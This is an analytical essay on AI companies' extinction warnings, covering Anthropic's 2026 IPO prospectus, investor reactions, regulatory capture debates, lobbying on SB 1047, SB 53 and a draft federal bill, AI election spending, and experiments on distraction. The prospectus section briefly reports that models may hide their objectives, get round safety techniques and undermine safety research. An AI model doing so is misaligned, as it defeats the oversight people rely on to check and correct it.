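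A company must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Many of these are ordinary, such as competition and regulation, and others concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and admitted that some of its people were concerned about this.

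Some of the details in Anthropic's warnings are specific. It wrote that its models might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. Because the models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to tell whether they are safe. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

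Anthropic had legal reasons to include this warning, though critics could easily read it as a boast about how powerful Claude is. American securities law requires companies to describe the important risks of buying their shares, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves one out and they lose money. Amodei had already said publicly that the chance of AI destroying humanity was between 10 and 25 percent, so Anthropic's lawyers would hardly have let the company omit the subject. They also had reason to include too much, because it is harder to sue a company over a risk it disclosed.

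The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of either marketing or sincerity, since Anthropic would have had to write something like it even if it had expected the warning to put investors off. The law doesn't dictate the exact words, so Anthropic had some choice about tone, but parts of the text would still make poor advertising. For example, reading that the models are getting better at hiding their objectives would not reassure a bank considering giving Claude access to its accounts.

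### The first day of trading

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO by selling shares at $83 each, breaking the $75 billion record that Musk's SpaceX set in June. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50. According to CBS News, the price briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17, up 17 percent from the offer price, even though American share indexes were at their lowest in seven months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

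News organisations disagreed about what this made the company worth. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) put it at about $1.75 trillion. They probably counted different numbers of shares. The higher figure equals Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price plus 17 percent.

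Whichever of these figures is right, investors were eager to buy shares in a company that had told them its product might end humanity. The warnings didn't prevent a successful sale, but this doesn't show that they helped, because investors had many other reasons to buy. Anthropic was profitable and growing very fast, and its newest model was among the best available. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, attributes the sale's success to general demand for AI, which was strong enough to overcome worries about a bubble.

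If danger impressed investors enough, the break-in at Hugging Face should have helped OpenAI. Instead, OpenAI postponed its share sale because investor interest was weak. But it was also losing a great deal of money, so this mainly suggests that investors cared more about the accounts than about the warnings, which may still have had a small effect.

The sale also made Anthropic's founders extremely rich, which critics can point to as a possible motive for the warnings. The seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would still keep about $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. If they keep the pledge, greed becomes a less convincing explanation, though people can also want a high share price so they can give more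 away.

### What investors said about the warnings

Peck asked analysts and investors about extinction in September 2026, just after Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. The question didn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

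Singh did see some value in the attention, saying, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of meetings where a company pitches its shares to investors. This is the most direct support for Serazio's claim from anyone in finance. But Singh was describing the value of publicity, and publicity about a new product might have worked as well.

Other investors thought the warnings could do harm. Paul Kedrosky said some were afraid that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, leaving the other shareholders with a smaller share. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was much more worried about an ordinary failure. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after sending customers a faulty software update. An investor who thinks like Malek might take a story about uncontrollable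 AI agents as a sign that a costly failure is coming.

Peck spoke to only a few people, and investors don't always know what influences them. Economists have a better method, called an event study. They estimate how much a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day, and treat the rest of the movement as the effect of that day's news. Suppose a share usually moves one and a half times as much as the market, and the market falls by 1 percent on the day of a warning. The share should fall by 1.5 percent. If it rises by 0.5 percent, the warning may have added 2 percent to the company's value.

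Nobody appears to have published an event study of extinction warnings by AI companies. Such a study would be difficult because Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded when Coxon resigned, and OpenAI's still aren't. Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, but both are so large that any effect on their shares would be hard to detect. Amodei published his second essay after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, but he also used it to announce the company's delay, so investors had both the warning and the delay to react to.

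There doesn't seem to be an investor experiment either, although it would be easier to run. Researchers could show the same accounts of an invented AI company to two randomly chosen groups of investors, add an extinction warning for one group, and ask everyone how much they would pay for the shares. A third group could read a warning about mistakes in the company's software, to test whether a warning about extinction has a different effect. Without such an experiment, Serazio's claim is plausible but untested.

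The clearest examples of fear attracting money come from people who were already afraid. Musk's fear of Google was one reason he donated to OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Warnings can help an AI company raise money, as Serazio says, but the mechanism here differed from the one he describes. These donors and investors wanted careful people to build a dangerous technology, and they didn't need the danger to convince them that AI would be useful at work.

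### Why would a company frighten its customers?

Seymour admits that it seems strange for an industry to say its product could wipe out humanity. Most industries play down the dangers of their products. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that smoking causes cancer, and Doctorow recalls that the Sackler family's company told its regulator that the painkiller OxyContin wasn't addictive. If warning of danger were good advertising, other companies should have discovered this long ago.

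The critics answer that AI's danger, unlike the cancer risk of cigarettes, is evidence that the product is useful. This is reasonable for hacking and other abilities that customers want, but weaker for loss of control, which customers don't want. The critics can also point out that AI companies are much less open about harms they could be sued for now. Jones suspects that talk of extinction covers up everyday harms such as copyright theft.

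Turing and Good warned about AI before today's AI companies existed. Critics can answer that a company may still use an old idea to sell a new product. But if its founders held the idea before they had a product, the simplest explanation for their warnings is that they believe them.

Many of the people who give the warnings also have little to gain from AI sales. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Critics reply that such people can help the companies without being paid, and may want attention or research money. Former employees may also keep shares in the company and so benefit if the price rises. These replies are enough to defend Serazio's claim, because he doesn't say that anyone intends to sell AI. They give little support to Jones's claim, since he would need to explain why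 people with no product keep making the same sales pitch.

The warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular", and people who fear a product may refuse to use it or vote for politicians who want to restrict it. On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Executives who gave such warnings only to impress investors took a considerable risk that the warnings would be used against their companies.

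The critics can answer that the warnings may still help companies more than they hurt them. A lawsuit takes years and may fail, whereas Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion within days. A warning that backfires could still have been meant as advertising, since advertisers sometimes misjudge their audiences. Companies may also hope the warnings lead to rules that suit them better than their rivals.

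Some of the industry's opponents think the whole argument is a distraction. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer are hostile to the large technology companies, but they argue that calling talk of doom advertising "falls woefully short" as an explanation. They worry about lost jobs and about officials using AI to revoke visas. Someone who dismisses every claim about AI's power as a sales pitch may not notice when AI is powerful enough to do such things.

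The leaders' later actions could help distinguish between the explanations. Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI development after the nonprofits had sued and Anthropic had received the money from its share sale. If he had been warning about AI only to raise the price of that sale, he would have had good reason to stop. But he still has models to sell and a share price to protect, so he could also have continued for commercial reasons.

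## Do companies use the warnings to shape regulation in their favour?

Even if a warning about AI doesn't help a company sell its products, it can still make the company money by leading to a favourable law. When regulated companies shape rules to their own advantage, it is called regulatory capture, and two groups accuse AI companies of it for nearly opposite reasons. Investors and smaller developers say that fear of AI will produce strict licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Critics of the industry say that talk of future dangers lets companies delay rules about what they are doing now.

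If the investors are right, the companies that warn about AI should ask for strict rules and still want them when a legislature is about to pass some, whereas the critics would expect these companies to prefer rules that are weak, voluntary or far off. AI companies have lobbied on such laws since at least 2022, so both predictions can be compared with their record.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The investors' version comes mostly from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published his essay on it in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Andreessen borrowed the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from economists, who took them from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was wicked, while bootleggers gained from it because they could sell alcohol illegally without competition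 from lawful shops. In the debate about AI, Andreessen's Baptists are the people spreading a moral panic, and his bootleggers are those who earn money from regulation (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are sincere and right. His example is the American banking reform of 2010. Campaigners wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but in his account the big banks took over the reform and ended up much larger. He expected AI regulation to produce a cartel in the same way.

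A strict law can protect large companies because much of the cost of obeying it is the same for companies of any size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 percent of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, might be unable to meet a rule about later misuse however much they spent, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have copied it.

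Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open models and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that harmed start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The LinkedIn co-founder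 Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

Amodei's reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic sells to start-ups that build products on its models, but it competes with those that train their own. If a rule stopped start-ups from training their own models, Anthropic would lose few customers and might gain some.

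Sacks's accusation has a different weakness. The leaders of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have played down the danger of extinction for years, but if fear reliably produced rules that protected large companies, they would have reason to spread it too. A defender of Andreessen could answer that licensing would mainly help the two or three companies with the best models and would hurt other large companies along with the start-ups.

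### Future dangers as a way to postpone rules

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the German research group AlgorithmWatch, makes the critics' case. It begins in December 1953, when American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. New evidence that smoking was harmful might have led the government to act, so the executives decided to keep asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies found a new method, which is to direct attention to a possible catastrophe so that the harm they already do looks small.

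The main evidence comes from Europe. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk dealt with proven problems and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

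The sequence is suggestive, but European lawmakers added rules about future dangers without removing those about present conduct. The Commission's first draft of the law, from 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 added such rules, with extra duties for the most capable models, and kept rules on uses such as hiring and policing.

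In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on hiring, policing and similar uses by up to 16 months, as one would expect if Kayser-Bril's argument were right. However, the reasons it gave, that technical standards weren't ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on businesses, have little to do with extinction.

Kayser-Bril suggests that the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning all this together.

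### Licensing in 2023, lobbying before and after

Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023 is the best evidence for Andreessen's side. Altman proposed a new government agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. This was close to what a company seeking to profit from regulation would want, since OpenAI had the most capable model at the time. But Altman also told the senators that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source developers.

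OpenAI had already been lobbying in Europe for weaker rules. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had written to EU officials the previous year to argue that its general-purpose models shouldn't automatically count as high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it told them. This counts against both versions of the argument, since Andreessen's theory implies that OpenAI would ask for more regulation, and Kayser-Bril's implies that it would talk about catastrophe.

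Companies that didn't warn about extinction also lobbied for weak European rules. In late 2023, for instance, the French developer Mistral opposed binding duties for general-purpose models, with the French government's support.

California's SB 1047 was then a better test because it was a specific bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out small rivals might have supported the bill, although the cost threshold would have exempted most of them.

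OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made some of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Marc Andreessen had made almost the opposite complaint, that regulation would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors.

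By May 2025 Altman no longer wanted the government to approve models in advance. The Washington Post reported that he told senators such a requirement would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about regulators, but OpenAI was more supportive of licensing when no legislature was close to imposing it.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so they would not apply to the start-up in the earlier example. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI instead asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had made certain federal or European safety commitments.

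Anthropic's endorsement counts against Sacks's argument, since a law that exempts small companies is a poor way to shut them out. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic was willing to sacrifice its own interests. The company already published a safety policy, so the law required little of it and somewhat more of large competitors that had been less open. Getting its own practices written into law would be a limited kind of regulatory capture, and the public might also benefit.

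Other companies were trying to get Congress to override state rules on AI. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the industry flew a dozen congressional aides, some of whom worked for members leading on AI policy, to Austin, Texas. There they met executives and lobbyists from these companies, including Google and Nvidia.

### Anthropic's draft bill

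In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

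Amodei had warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Because the test includes the word "imminent", a model that evaluators expected to become dangerous over such a period might not meet the test until most of the period had passed.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, and both would override California's SB 53 and similar state laws, so Anthropic was offering to give up a law it had endorsed a year earlier. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and require them to have a licence, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress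 a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the draft would also let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. State courts and legislatures would also lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that a dangerous model might be harder to stop under the draft than under existing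 law, though he prefers the draft's provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

Andreessen's theory doesn't predict this draft. A company trying to shut out competitors would want expensive licences and a powerful regulator, but Anthropic proposed neither. Kayser-Bril's theory fits better because the draft's rules are weak, but it predicts weak rules about present harms. The draft did little to weaken those, since it left child safety laws and various other state laws alone. Its lenient rules were about the catastrophes Anthropic itself warns of.

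A third explanation is that Anthropic was protecting itself. It had been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the administration's adviser had accused it of fear-mongering. A company in that position has reason to fear that officials will use safety powers to punish it, and would want an independent court to make the final decision. Hashim also thinks the draft came from a company focused on protecting itself. But if Anthropic believes what it says about extinction, it should worry at least as much about a regulator that can't stop its competitors.

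Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like. He called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised a revision. Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering lawmakers such a draft, even as a template, still seemed a very bad sign. On 7 December Amodei said that his staff had gone beyond their task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said he would join the lobbying personally from then on.

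Amodei's public proposals on pacing are much stricter than the draft, because they would let the government block training as well as releases. Perhaps the staff were careless, or perhaps the company asks for less in private than in public. The company's next draft should make it easier to tell which.

### Public statements and private requests

| Company | What its leaders said in public | What it lobbied for |
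|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI could cause extinction; in 2023, powerful models should need a licence | Lighter treatment of general-purpose models in the EU; no SB 1047; other commitments to count as compliance in California |
| Anthropic | AI could cause extinction; governments should be able to block dangerous models | A narrower SB 1047, then cautious support; SB 53; a weak federal bill that overrides some state laws |
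| Google | The head of its AI laboratory signed the extinction statement | No SB 1047; a federal law that overrides state rules |
| Musk's xAI | AI is a danger to humanity | Musk personally supported SB 1047 |
| Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is overblown | No SB 1047 |
| Nvidia | Extinction is "complete nonsense" | A federal law that overrides state rules |

OpenAI and Google fit the critics' prediction best, because their leaders warned of extinction while their lobbyists resisted the first serious American bill about catastrophic risk. But Meta, which had not given such warnings, resisted the bill too. This suggests that large companies generally dislike rules that bind them, whatever they say about AI's dangers.

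Anthropic and Musk are the main exceptions, and both have warned about AI more insistently than most of the industry. In this small group, those who warn more strongly also tend to support stricter rules, as one would expect if the warnings were partly sincere. Andreessen's theory predicts the same pattern, but the rules Anthropic and Musk supported mostly exempted small companies.

### Money in the 2026 elections

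Both sides have also spent money on elections, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are among its other large donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

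*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions to a connected nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit didn't spend the money on elections. The condition limits what Anthropic paid for directly, but a large gift for one purpose can often free a nonprofit to spend other donors' money on another.

The two networks fought hardest over a congressional seat in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write a law on AI safety, was running in the Democratic primary. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries.

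Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated its target but had not replaced him with a clear opponent of regulation. In November, committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

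AI super PACs spent $79 million in total on congressional races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. Its figure is higher partly because it includes groups that don't disclose their donors and money that the recipients had not yet spent on candidates. The center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, objects to both networks. It argues that a few very rich people are deciding which views on AI politicians hear, and that this would be a problem even if one network were right about regulation.

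Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules.

Brockman helps run OpenAI, whose chief executive asked for licensing in 2023, but he now pays for a campaign against heavy regulation. Anthropic gave money to the side that wants stricter rules, which is consistent with both sincere concern and Sacks's accusation.

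### Who pays the people who warn?

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has pointed out that groups warning of extinction depend on funders who share their fears, and that researchers who promote AI depend on funders who share their enthusiasm. Neither kind of funder has to tell anyone what to say. A donor who worries about extinction will naturally support people who already share that worry, and the money lets them write papers and visit legislators full time. Companies that pay for research into new uses of AI support its promoters in the same way. The number of people making an argument to legislators therefore partly reflects how much money is behind it.

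Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest philanthropic funder of work on extinction risk. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund, through another nonprofit, AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared these fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and towards licensing rules that would help the leading companies.

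The funder had links to those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute and one of its donors, has invested in Anthropic and might gain from rules that favour the company. But protecting that investment probably doesn't explain the institute's campaigns, because the institute has asked for a pause on training the most advanced models and for a ban on superintelligence, either of which would hurt Anthropic's business.

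Groups that focus on present harms have funders too. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose staff called the extinction statement hype, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In 2025 MacArthur and other foundations promised $500 million over five years for work to make AI serve people and communities. These groups generally have much less money than the AI companies, but they also have an interest in persuading donors that their subject is the urgent one.

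A company's interest in a claim doesn't refute it. Anthropic has an interest in the claim that AI might cause extinction, and Nvidia has one in the claim that it won't, but the two claims can't both be false. Andreessen accepts in his essay that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", although he later says people who study AI risk are "paid to be doomers". His own investments don't show that he is mistaken either.

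Speakers with an interest in the outcome are more likely to leave something out, so there is good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on them. For claims about regulation, the most useful evidence is usually the text of a bill. Anyone can read SB 53 and see that most of its duties don't apply to start-ups, whatever Sacks or Amodei says about them. Anthropic's claim to favour tough federal rules was harder to check, because the company had shown its draft only to a few congressional offices before somebody leaked it to the press.

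## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics think that warnings of extinction, whatever the intent behind them, draw the attention of people in power away from the harm AI already does, and that laws can neglect this harm as a result.

### The distraction argument

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument after the pause letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March 2023, they wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company ousted her after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers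 of large language models. The four researchers complained that the letter addressed none of the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

The letter's recommendations included legal liability for harm that AI causes, so "none" was too strong. The four agreed with some of the recommendations, including ways to tell synthetic media from real. They mainly complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the rest.

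That June an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it argued that such talk encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also said that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion. *Nature and the machines* replies that such an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong about extinction. That is a reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't rule out that the discussion draws attention away from other problems.

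BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a psychological version of the argument, in which lost privacy or misinformation seems trivial compared with the end of humanity: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

"Attention" can mean at least four things here:

- Public concern is how much people worry about a danger. Researchers can measure it with surveys and experiments.
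- Press space is the number of articles and broadcasts about a danger, which researchers can count.
- Research money is what governments, companies and foundations spend on studying a danger.
- Legislators' time includes hearings, bills and the work of their staff.

A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about biased hiring software. But committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, and what they spend on one problem they can't spend on the other. Evidence about public concern therefore doesn't show how talk of extinction affects budgets or laws.

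### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

In each study, one group read five headlines and their opening lines, which presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ mainly in subject.

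Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers realised that this question might mix up two different things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

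The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The last column shows how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this number is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
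|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
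| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven results about present harms are positive, though only one of those six is statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, most of the seven should be negative.

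The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It fits the BMJ's argument, because these participants thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The third study didn't repeat the result, although it was larger and asked each person to rate every harm instead of one chosen at random. The 95 percent confidence interval calculated from its numbers runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

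Participants in the third study also rated present harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, even after reading about extinction, but rated the two about equally for impact.

The experiments are good evidence of how people react to a few headlines, but they can't show what happens after years of repeated warnings, or whether the small effects last longer than a day. Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a parliament or a foundation can't act on all of them.

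The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

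### The argument in two premises

Swoboda and colleagues, who also examined the arguments from human frailty and from checkpoints, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
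3. It lets AI companies focus public discussion on future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who defends the warnings has to reject at least one. Swoboda and colleagues find both premises doubtful.

Their best objection is that investment grew while warnings of extinction were spreading. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings, since it attracted investors and alarmed people who feared that AI was advancing too fast.

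They similarly argue that money and power are enough to explain why politicians listen to technology executives. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. Many academics and campaigners signed the extinction statement too, so executives weren't the only ones speaking.

Warnings of extinction may still have changed which critics politicians heard. In a May 2023 letter published by the campaign group Free Press, a coalition complained that Geoffrey Hinton had received wide press coverage and requests for meetings from policymakers after leaving Google. When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru and other whistleblowers, he said her concerns weren't as "existential" as his. Hinton was already one of the most famous people in his field, so the subject of his warning can't explain all of the attention.

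The reply about companies rests on few examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in February 2024 Google's Sundar Pichai called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But Google had to respond to a public embarrassment, so its response is weak evidence of what companies tell lawmakers. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of any danger. On the other side, Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that when executives made voluntary promises to President Biden in the summer of 2023, they hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones.

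The evidence about politicians is also thin, and comes mainly from two examples. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) but vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as graver dangers. SB 1047 may still have taken time away from other subjects, because legislators spent months on it before the veto.

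Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one danger doesn't always reduce attention to another. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives one reason: social and political damage from today's AI could make other disasters more likely or harder to handle, so even someone who cares only about human survival has reason to reduce it. Some measures, such as outside audits and legal liability, address both present harms and the risk of extinction.

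Some measures address only one of these concerns. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased and toxic material from training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms and look useless to someone worried about extinction. A government with one team of AI specialists would then have to choose. They still conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which is fair because the critics who made it rarely offered evidence, though that doesn't show that distraction never happens.

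### Searches and grants after the 2023 statements

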